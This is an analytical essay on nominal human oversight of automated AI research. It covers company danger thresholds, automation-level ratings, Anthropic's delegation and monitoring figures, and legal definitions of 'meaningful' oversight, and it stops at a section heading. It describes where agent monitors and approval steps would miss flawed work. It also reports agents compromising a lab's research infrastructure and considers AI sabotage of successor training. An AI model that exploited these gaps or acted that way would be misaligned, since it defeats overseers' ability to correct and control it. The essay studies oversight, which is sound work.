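# Nominal human oversight of AI research, between uplift and autonomous substitution

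## What uplift, substitution and nominal oversight mean

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces new or better AI systems. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now give much of this work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can write and run code for hours on their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). People remain formally in charge because they approve or refuse what the agents produce. Oversight is nominal when a person must approve AI work but does not in practice check or change it.

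On an imagined working day at such a company, an agent reviews the results of earlier training runs and proposes training two small models, one on the usual data and one on data that has passed through a new filter, to see which scores higher on a set of reasoning problems. The researcher in charge looks at the summary and clicks approve. The agent writes the code, asks to merge it, and then asks for computing time, and the researcher clicks approve for each request. By late afternoon the agent has drafted a one-page conclusion that the filter helps and should go into the next large training run, and the researcher clicks approve for the fourth time. Parts of this day will be familiar to people in the industry. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, one employee says they haven't written any code for about five months.

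Developers have written thresholds for two dangers of AI used in research, uplift and autonomous substitution. Uplift is the gain in speed or output that human researchers get from using AI. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of research labour as AI being as useful to a company as having its staff work five times faster. Progress may speed up by less, since research also needs computing power. Autonomous substitution is AI doing research work in place of people, without needing their contribution.

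It helps to distinguish uplift from substitution because uplift can do harm while people still direct every step. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how faster research could bring offensive capabilities before the defences against them and leave institutions less time to respond. Substitution adds a loss of control. As fewer people do the work, fewer know it well enough to find errors. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. A company that waits for this extreme can miss the harm from faster research. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

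The working day above doesn't clearly fit either danger. Judged by output, it was uplift, since one researcher finished an experiment in a day that might have taken a week. But uplift is a gain to something the researcher does, and it is hard to say what this researcher did. Someone looking for substitution would see that a person approved each step and conclude that people were still needed. The approvals took only a few minutes, but that doesn't show whether the person's part was important. AI researchers interviewed in 2024 by Epoch AI, a research group, described hypotheses as quick and implementation as slow, and both as crucial. A person can therefore contribute a lot in very little time, so the answer depends on what the researcher did in those minutes.

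### What a person can add in each phase

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published by Epoch AI, lists the tasks in which to look for that contribution. It divides AI R&D into six phases and more than sixty tasks, modelled on the database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. The essay presents the views of Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, not those of Epoch AI. OpenAI has since adopted the taxonomy to sort what its researchers' agents do. The middle column below follows the short descriptions in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

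| Phase | The work in it | What a person can add |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing the question; stopping a line of work that leads nowhere |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Setting the measure of success before any result is in |
| Build | Code and datasets | Correcting code or data that departs from the design |
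| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Stopping or repairing a run that has gone wrong |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployments, outside work | Interpreting the result, looking for other explanations, deciding whether to trust it |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Answering for a claim, or holding it back |

A person's early contributions affect every later step of the research. In the example, the agent chose both the question and the measure of success, which was a set of reasoning problems. If the new filter happens to favour text that resembles those problems, the filtered model will score higher without reasoning any better, even if the code is flawless. The researcher could have noticed this most easily at the first approval. By the fourth, they see only a favourable score and a paragraph explaining it.

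People seem to add less and less to the building and running once somebody has fixed the goal and the measure. Anthropic tests each new model of Claude, its AI, by giving it code that trains a small model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. In Epoch AI's terms, these skills mostly belong to Decide and Analyze.

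OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It says people still choose the research goals, select which ideas and findings to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text its coding agents produced. This is weaker evidence that people set the direction than it looks, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. An agent could decide the direction of a month's work in one paragraph, which would barely change that fraction.

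A person's judgement does not always improve the work, either. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour, gave various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared the model's choice with the human's. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, so the figures cannot be used to rank people against models in general. They suggest that the number of corrections a person makes is a poor measure of their contribution, since some corrections make the work worse.

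### The automation scale, and the level at which AI leads

Denain, Kwon and Ho also rate each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it they think current AI automates.

| Level | AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; AI adds nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The same work in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Makes parts of the task meaningfully faster or better | "Mostly drives and reviews everything" |
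| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close human direction | Makes the calls and stitches the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task end to end from a high-level request | "Supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

Level 4 matters most for nominal oversight, and it is no longer rare. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its R&D work in August 2026.

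Two researchers might each give an agent the filter experiment. The first reads the plan, notices that the two models would train for different lengths of time, sends it back, and later reruns part of the analysis before accepting the conclusion. The second glances at the summaries, sees that the tests pass, and approves. In both cases the agent completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Only the word "course-corrects" in the definition might distinguish the two cases, but the definition doesn't say how often the person must correct the agent, so one correction a month would be enough.

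A strict rater could move the second researcher's work up to level 5 because a few clicks amount to little involvement, while a lenient one could leave it at level 4 because a person did approve the outputs. The same work can therefore count as AI-led or autonomous depending on the rater, and the essay calls its ratings "quite subjective". Raters have less room to disagree at the lower levels, because somebody who reviews everything, or who makes the decisions and combines the pieces, has to know what the pieces are. At level 4, a person can do everything the definition describes by looking only at outputs, and Bodkin and colleagues observe that the definition "does not require understanding".

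This complaint is about reading "AI leads, human supervises" as evidence that supervision took place, which the scale was not meant to show. Denain, Kwon and Ho wanted to track how close AI is to automating research, and the AI's share of the task is the right thing to rate for that purpose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also treats the amount of AI R&D that AI performs and the quality of oversight over its agents as separate measurements.

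A further difficulty is that the request that starts a level 4 task, which the essay calls a "high-level ask", may come from an agent. The scale rates tasks one at a time, so it is easy to assume that a person made each request. In the working day above, the request to write the code came from the agent's own proposal, and the request to draft a conclusion came from its own run. Each task could be rated level 4 even though no person asked for anything more specific than "improve the training data". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes where this leads in his outline of the stages of AI adoption, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. At the last stage, hundreds to thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic one stage short of that and moving towards it.

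### Having the power, understanding the work, using the power

De facto autonomy means that results would be much the same if an automatic yes replaced the human approver. It concerns how much difference the person makes, whereas nominal oversight concerns what the person does, so either can occur without the other. If a researcher checks all of an agent's code for a year and finds nothing to change, the oversight is not nominal, yet an automatic yes would have given the same results that year. A researcher who approves the code and conclusion unread is overseeing nominally, but may have picked the question and the measure of success that morning. Replacing that researcher altogether would still change the research.

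Whether the results would be "much the same" also depends on how much the changed decisions matter, not just on how many would change. Suppose the researcher decides four requests a day over 250 working days, or 1,000 in total, and refuses two. An automatic yes would match 99.8% of those decisions, which suggests de facto autonomy. But if one of the two refusals kept a serious flaw out of a large training run, automatic approval would change the year's results a great deal, because flaws in a trained model are hard to remove and may escape detection.

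Chan and colleagues propose comparing how human teams, AI systems alone, and mixed teams of people and AI perform on the same research tasks. If the people in a mixed team mainly oversee the AI, and the team does better than the AI alone, then their oversight is improving the output. Equal results would suggest de facto autonomy, at least on the tasks compared. A short set of tasks could easily include none of the rare failures that overseers are needed to catch.

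"Human in the loop", the usual phrase for all these arrangements, does not distinguish between the formal power to say no, the understanding needed to use that power, and its actual use. Chan and colleagues define oversight more carefully, saying that an actor has it to the extent that it understands the R&D process and exercises informed control over it. They also distinguish the capacity to oversee from the oversight an organisation achieves, since a company with enough experts and monitoring tools may still forgo oversight through negligence or to save money.

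Formal power is the easiest of these to document. Chan and colleagues suggest several metrics, including a permission list of which actions AI systems may take and how much human approval each requires. The researcher in the example would appear on such a list four times. The list would be accurate, but it would not record whether the researcher could tell a good experiment from a bad one.

People's understanding of the work is harder to maintain. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore, and an OpenAI colleague who posts under the name roon has written that there is "really no choice" but to have another copy of the model read the first copy's output. Bodkin and colleagues, who collected both remarks, also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood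 the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. The experiments did not test AI research, but a similar effect there is plausible. If it occurs, people who stop doing the research will gradually lose the ability to check it.

Nobody reads everything, but I think skipping the code weakens oversight much less than skipping the research decisions. Programmers stopped writing machine-level code decades ago, and Chan and colleagues point out that higher-level languages let people build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. Agents also leave extensive logs that people can inspect, usually more than human researchers do. But a compiler translates a program that somebody has already specified. The agent in the example also decided what to test and what the result meant, and a person who skips those parts has no specification of their own to check the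 result against.

Refusals and corrections show that overseers have used their power to intervene, but Bodkin and colleagues warn against treating these interventions as evidence of understanding. A count of interventions does not distinguish people who understand the code from people who keep sending it back until the failures stop, which an automatic test could do. A low count is just as ambiguous, since the approver may be inattentive, or may be attentive and working with a reliable agent.

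General commitments to human oversight don't specify which of these they require. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, declared in 2024 that no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes as Anthropic's chief science officer that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Four clicks a day would count as approval but probably not as assistance. Under the definition that Chan and colleagues use, they would count as oversight only to the extent that the researcher understood what was on the screen.

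Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless, which seems slightly too strong. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which its training ran after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Nobody needed to understand each experiment to do this. The power to stop work without understanding it is useful in such emergencies, but it stops everything at once and doesn't help find the one experiment whose conclusion is wrong.

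## How danger thresholds treat a person who only approves

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability or effect at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds for AI R&D, and none mentions human approval. Some are job-level anchors, defined by a human role that AI could fill, such as an entry-level researcher. Others are acceleration multipliers, defined by how many times faster AI progress runs than in a baseline period.

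The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has one threshold of each kind. Anthropic will treat its models as having crossed the first if they "would be able to fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. It will treat them as having crossed the second if AI capabilities improve at twice the pace they did before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and mixes both kinds of threshold. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on its legal duties and still called the framework the foundation of its approach. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has an anchor and a multiplier, but puts no number on the multiplier.

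Suppose AI agents do 95% of the labour on a company's research team, from choosing the experiments to writing the conclusions. People do the other 5%, which is reading summaries and clicking approve, and they reject nothing all year.

| Developer | What crosses the threshold | Type | The invented team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace its entire research staff | Job-level anchor | Depends on whether approving counts as research |
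| Anthropic | AI progress doubles, largely through automation | Acceleration multiplier | Crosses only if progress doubles |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Job-level anchor | Almost certainly crosses |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Job-level anchor | Depends on how good the agents are |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Acceleration multiplier | Crosses only at fivefold speed |
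| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Job-level anchor | Depends on whether approving counts as research |
| Google DeepMind | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Acceleration multiplier | Depends on what counts as substantial |

OpenAI's High level measures uplift against the help of one good assistant per researcher. The hypothetical team easily meets this standard, because agents that do 95% of the work help more than that. The only safeguard OpenAI attaches to the High level in that part of the framework is stronger security, which doesn't require anyone to read the research. At the Critical level, however, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so its interpretation of a few words could determine whether it has to stop.

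### Whether work is "fully" automated while an approver remains

On a strict reading, the invented team hasn't fully automated anything. The company still needs people to approve experiments before they run, and that approval is part of a research scientist's job. AI that does 95% of a job has not taken over the whole job. The strict reading makes sense because the last 5% can include choosing what to study.

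On a functional reading, the team has already crossed the threshold. Its members made no choices and rejected nothing, so a script that approved everything would have produced the same year of research. Anthropic's wording supports this reading because it concerns what models would be able to do, not what staff are doing. If the threshold depended on what staff were doing, a company could stay below it indefinitely by paying someone to approve everything.

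The functional reading is harder to apply, though, because nobody at the company has seen what happens without the approvers. The company could find out with a removal test, which compares results under human approval with results under automatic approval. None of the thresholds calls for one. A company that has never run one can honestly say it doesn't know whether its models could replace its staff.

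Whether nominal oversight crosses a threshold also depends on how many teams it affects. Anthropic's anchor covers its entire research staff, so a third of the teams could have only nominal oversight without crossing it, as long as the others still did research that AI could not. Google DeepMind's anchor concerns any team, which most naturally means every team but could also mean at least one.

An older wording of Anthropic's policy dealt with approvers better. In March 2025 the company set a threshold at the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Senior colleagues have always approved junior researchers' work, so their approval doesn't show that the junior job still needs a human. The invented team would have crossed this threshold with little dispute. On February 10, 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6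 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, and the threshold now in force is anchored to the whole research staff, including the people who approve.

Job-level anchors also have a more basic problem that rewording "fully" would not solve. They describe a model's capabilities, but whether oversight is nominal depends on how people behave. If two companies use the same model and only one has lost its oversight, the anchor still applies equally to both. People can stop checking even mediocre agents, and the results may then be worse than if the agents were superhuman.

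OpenAI's Critical anchor is an extreme case because it applies only to a superhuman research scientist. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for separating such an agent from today's models, which already outperform people at narrow tasks. The essay also notes that in the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's safety report for that model, biology had two outside evaluators and cybersecurity had three, while AI self-improvement was the only tracked category with none. OpenAI therefore decides both what "superhuman" means and whether a model qualifies.

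### The arithmetic of acceleration

Acceleration multipliers don't depend on what "fully" means, but AI can take over nearly all the labour in a project without making it much faster. Suppose a project spends 80% of its time waiting for computing power and 20% on labour. If agents do 95% of the labour in negligible time and people do the other 5% at their usual speed, the labour takes a twentieth as long as before. The project then takes 0.80 + 0.20/20 = 0.81 of its original time, so it runs 1/0.81, or about 1.23, times as fast, which is far below a twofold threshold.

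With an even split between waiting and labour, the project needs 0.50 + 0.025 = 0.525 of its old time and runs about 1.9 times as fast, still short of double. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If waiting takes a share *w* of the time and labour shrinks by a factor *k*, the speed-up is 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*). In the last column below, human labour is zero, as it would be if approval were automatic.

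| Share of time spent waiting for computing power | Speed with 5% of the labour left | Speed with an automatic yes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 10 |

When computing power is scarce, removing the approvers adds about 1% to the speed, too small a change to detect in the pace of AI progress. When computing power is plentiful, removing them raises the speed from 6.9 to 10, which gives the company a strong reason to do it. A professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected that once people become the bottleneck, companies will try to remove them "by all means". The invented team can't reach OpenAI's fivefold threshold unless waiting takes less than about 16% of project time.

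Anthropic's twofold threshold is also harder to reach than the table suggests, because it measures progress in AI capabilities, not the speed of projects. The policy gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, and computing power still triples, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. By the table, research on algorithms can run three times as fast only if waiting takes no more than about 30% of project time. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified the definition after readers noticed that the previous wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier.

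An approver can keep a company below the threshold by being slow. In the even split, a project that used to take 100 days takes 52.5. If finished work then sits unchecked for a total of ten days until somebody clicks approve, the project takes 62.5 days and the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

This arithmetic assumes the agents run the same experiments people would have run. If they chose experiments well enough to need half the computing time, the project with 80% waiting would take 41% of its old time and run 2.4 times as fast. Chan and colleagues think limited computing power could dampen acceleration but still find some speed-up plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recounts METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the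 increase to AI. A doubling is hard to reconcile with projects that spend 80% of their time waiting, although a 1.3-fold increase is not.

An advantage of multipliers is that they don't depend on who does the work. If progress does speed up, a company can't avoid the threshold by keeping a human approver. Anthropic does consider the cause, to exclude gains from more staff or computing power, but automation only has to be a plausible and substantial part of the explanation. Agents that do 95% of the labour would meet that condition regardless of who approves their work. Anthropic can also act before progress doubles, because the threshold covers expected as well as observed doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expected future models.

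OpenAI's multiplier takes effect later, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. Its example of fivefold speed is developing a new model generation in four weeks, and that pace must last for several months. If "several" means three, the company could produce three new generations before it had to halt.

Nominal oversight may also matter less when research doesn't speed up, because governments and people working on defences have as much time as before. However, this applies only to the worry about fast progress. An unnoticed flaw that an agent puts into a training run does as much damage at 1.2 times the old speed as at five times.

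Anthropic has a threshold separate from the one for AI R&D that fits this danger better. It covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage which makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where models could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety. The invented team might well cross this threshold however slowly it worked, and unread approvals would make sabotage easier. The safeguards give less assurance that people will understand the work. Anthropic recommends code review without specifying that people should do it, and for automated R&D it plans to log all critical development work and have AI analyse the logs. The threshold also excludes ordinary mistakes that nobody notices, because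 it covers only sabotage.

### What "assistance" adds to "approval"

In Beijing in 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety drew a red line that depends on human involvement. As Bodkin and colleagues quote it, the line rules out any AI that can replicate or upgrade itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". A system does not have to reach any particular speed or level of skill to cross this line.

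A person can give approval in advance or without knowing much about what they are approving. The word "explicit" rules out treating silence as approval, so a system that goes ahead when nobody objects within an hour would break the rule. It doesn't clearly rule out a standing order that approves every change that passes the tests.

"Assistance" must mean something more than approval, or the scientists had no reason to include it. Somebody who assists does part of the work. The people on the hypothetical team only approve, so the team breaks the rule even though all its approvals are in order. This makes the Beijing wording stricter about nominal oversight than any of the company thresholds.

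How much stricter the rule is depends on how much help counts as assistance. On a weak reading, fixing a typo or paying for more computing time is enough, so the invented team could easily comply. On a strong reading, the person must provide help the AI could not have managed without. The phrase about what a system is able to do supports the strong reading. But under that reading, a model that could improve itself alone would break the rule even at a company where people carefully directed every step. The company could try to comply by locking the model out of its computers until a person lets it in, but that person would again only be giving approval.

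Bodkin and colleagues argue that meaningful adherence to the statement requires people to understand what AI has written and to answer for it. That aim is reasonable, but neither word quite means that, so a rule meant to protect understanding would have to mention it. A technician can assist by replacing a broken chip during a training run without understanding the research, and a reviewer who follows every line but finds nothing to change has not assisted.

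The word "assistance" is also easily left out of the red line. Field and colleagues quote the line in their introduction as requiring only explicit human approval, while their prepared interview question includes "approval and assistance". The version without "assistance" would allow everything the invented team does.

### "Meaningful" oversight in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December, use the word "meaningful" instead. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes the companies' own safety frameworks as a foundation for both laws.

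California's SB 53 uses the word "meaningful" in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. In one kind of incident, a model acting without "meaningful human oversight", intervention or supervision carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 referred only to the absence of meaningful human intervention, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's. Neither SB 53 nor the June bill defines "meaningful".

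The phrase helps decide when a model's conduct counts as its own, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise AI R&D. The more generously a court reads "meaningful", the fewer incidents this part of California's definition covers. Suppose an agent on the invented team breaks into other companies' servers to get training data and does two billion dollars of damage, after a person approved its plan, which read "collect more data". If that approval counts as meaningful oversight, the incident falls outside this part of the definition, though it might still fall under another part, which covers models that evade the control of their developer or user.

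California's clause applies only if oversight, intervention and supervision are all missing. It would not apply to a person who watched the agent closely but never stepped in, because that person would have supervised it. New York's original clause could have applied in the same case, because nobody intervened. A court or regulator would still have to decide whether "meaningful" refers to the time a person spent, what they understood or what they changed.

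Neither law treats automating AI research as a danger in itself. SB 53 does require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including for research. A company could meet that requirement by describing a process in which a person approves everything.

### What researchers said about drawing a line

Field and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 whether there should be red lines for automated AI R&D, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about red lines, and even supporters saw problems. The interviewers invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the counts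 are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, and the objections are more useful.

A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. For example, a rule that a person must approve every code change is concrete, and an inspector could quickly check it from the records, but the invented team would fully comply with it. A rule against autonomous self-improvement is closer to the danger, but the interviewees found such abstract limits hard to measure. One pointed out that AI is hard to separate from ordinary software, since even optimising a compiler involves some intelligence.

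They also worried about enforcement. A researcher at a leading company called it "a nightmare" to get people to prove they were following such rules, and others thought it would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. This objection has some force for nominal oversight, because records show that a person clicked but not whether they were paying attention. Finding that out could mean watching researchers at work, which many of them would resent.

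Interviewees also disagreed about timing. One said that a red line set too early could hold back useful work, and that a line set too late would be useless when people needed it. Another expected that AI might soon reach any limit set now without much happening, so that a ban would only do harm. Anthropic raised its threshold from entry-level research to the work of its whole research staff. A defender could say that the old line proved too low, and a critic could say that the company moved it as its models came close. The published wordings alone aren't enough to tell which is right. A former researcher at a leading company, who called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", saw the appeal of crude rules in this situation.

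Sceptics of red lines often preferred transparency. Field and colleagues report that almost all the interviewees favoured transparency measures, though only five clearly said they preferred them to rigid thresholds. One interviewee wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed. The common proposals were reports on how far companies had automated AI R&D, more visibility into how they use models internally, and meaningful human oversight, again without a definition. Such reports would at least show that agents did 95% of the invented team's work, but readers would also need to know what the people did in the other 5% to judge the oversight.

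## Anthropic: the share of research led by AI and the pace of progress

Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its research and engineering it delegates to Claude, and METR has estimated how fast the company's models are improving. Readers can therefore compare delegation with the pace of progress at this one company and ask how much either reveals about the people in charge.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company first released Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines of production code that it can trace to Claude. Its figure is probably an underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from automatic generators. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

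People could still review all of this code carefully, but its volume makes that hard. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to review the extra lines whether or not they are useful. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes would now need eight hours to read them with the same care. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck.

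Anthropic now has Claude review code as well as write it, checking proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. When Anthropic tried the tool on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The engineers who wrote that code had missed those bugs, so the tool adds protection. But it would have missed the rest, and an engineer who knows that Claude has already checked a change has a reason to look less closely. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anthropic's analysis estimated how much the tool would add to human review, but did not account for the possibility that people would review less carefully once they had it.

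In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. An engineer who spent that whole working month checking the fixes would have had about 13 minutes for each one.

A short review is less of a problem when the result is easy to confirm. In another of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. The engineer didn't need to follow every step, because anyone could check whether the jobs still crashed. Checking whether a new data filter improves a model's reasoning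 is much harder, especially if the same agent chose the measure and interpreted the result.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure broader than lines of code, by which Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company first collected about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much of the work AI did. Finally, a separate Claude model rated the tasks on Epoch AI's published automation scale.

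None of the work Anthropic measured was rated level 5, full autonomy. More than 90% was rated level 3 or higher. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves about two-thirds at level 3, where AI collaborates but people still direct it closely and make the decisions. But the share that Claude led rose from below 1% in February to a quarter in only six months.

Work records are good evidence of what Claude did, but weaker evidence of whether the people who approved its work were paying attention. A separate model assigns the levels, so the investigating model doesn't grade its own findings, though two versions of Claude may well share blind spots.

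A single percentage also doesn't show which tasks Claude leads. If the 26% were all routine repairs, it would matter less than a 5% share that included choosing the data for the next model.

Anthropic also tracks an intervention rate, the share of AI tasks in which its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over before the end. Anthropic says this rate has fallen steadily for a year, even on the most complex and open-ended tasks. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Claude also judges these sessions, and it counts one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

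Under this definition, less checking could raise the success rate even if the model had not improved, because a researcher who stops looking also stops correcting. This probably doesn't explain most of the rise, since the judge still requires clear success. Claude also improved enormously over a similar period at making training code run faster, a test in which human attention doesn't affect the score. But a falling intervention rate can't show whether people were checking less.

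### Whose next step was better

In Level 4 work, a person still sets the direction, so it matters how well Claude could do that part. Anthropic's most direct evidence is a comparison of Claude's choice of next research step with the researcher's, in which a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic took the moments it compared from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark.

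Selecting moments this way favours Claude, since the human choice was already known to be weak. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these cases. This selection is biased against the models, since a strong human move leaves little room for improvement.

The two sets together give a rough idea of what would happen if Claude chose every next step. Suppose Mythos Preview's choice is better at 64% of the weak moments and 20% of the strong ones. It would then be better at half of all moments only if about 68% of them were weak, because 0.68 × 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.20 is about 0.50. Anthropic's researchers seem unlikely to spend that much of their time on detours. If they don't, letting Claude make every choice would have made the research worse more often than better,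 at least with the models of April 2026.

A researcher who took Claude's advice only when their own judgment was weak would do better than either the researcher or Claude alone. But nobody knows during a session when that is, so the researcher has to judge each suggestion on its merits, which takes some understanding of the problem. Someone who approves everything accepts the bad suggestions along with the good ones.

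Anthropic never carried out Claude's suggestions to see where they led, so the test is not a removal test. The judge could only compare the two proposals based on what happened after the researcher's choice. It might undervalue a good idea that nobody tried, or prefer a suggestion because it resembled what eventually worked.

### Losing track of one's own work

Anthropic has published remarks from internal discussions that give some idea of how delegation affects the people in charge. One employee described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter. On other days everything breaks, they don't understand why, and they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, so they don't show how common this experience is. The account is still worrying for oversight, because on the good days there was no sign that the employee had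 lost track, and they found out only when something failed.

Another employee missed the small favours that colleagues used to do for each other, such as helping to get a script running. Each favour created "a little mutual awareness". Claude's help is faster but doesn't do this. The loss is partly social, but it also affects oversight, because a colleague who had helped with a script knew something about it and might notice if its results looked odd. When Claude helps instead, there may be only one person who knows the script, or none.

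Managers have always approved work they didn't do and couldn't fully follow. The head of a research group doesn't read every line of the group's code, but nobody calls that nominal oversight, because somebody in the group understands each part the head skips and can be relied on to raise problems. One Anthropic employee got results from Claude in a day or two with "pretty minimal help from me", and said the same results from a junior colleague would have been mildly impressive. If a junior colleague had done the work instead of Claude, a second person would have known something about it.

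In the last stage of AI adoption that Boris Cherny outlined in July 2026, people monitor by exception, looking at an agent's work only when something marks it as unusual. Anthropic hadn't reached that stage by his account, but its monitoring of agents already works similarly.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A monitoring system checked actions before the agents carried them out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system analyses what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

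No group of people could carefully read 100,000 transcripts a week, so some filter of this kind is necessary. Its usefulness depends on what it treats as an exception. Anthropic's real-time system is meant to stop dangerous operations, such as an agent harming the company's computers. A badly designed experiment with a confident summary looks like ordinary work, so it would probably pass both systems. The researcher who approved it would then be the only person likely to catch the flaw.

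### The risk reports of February and August

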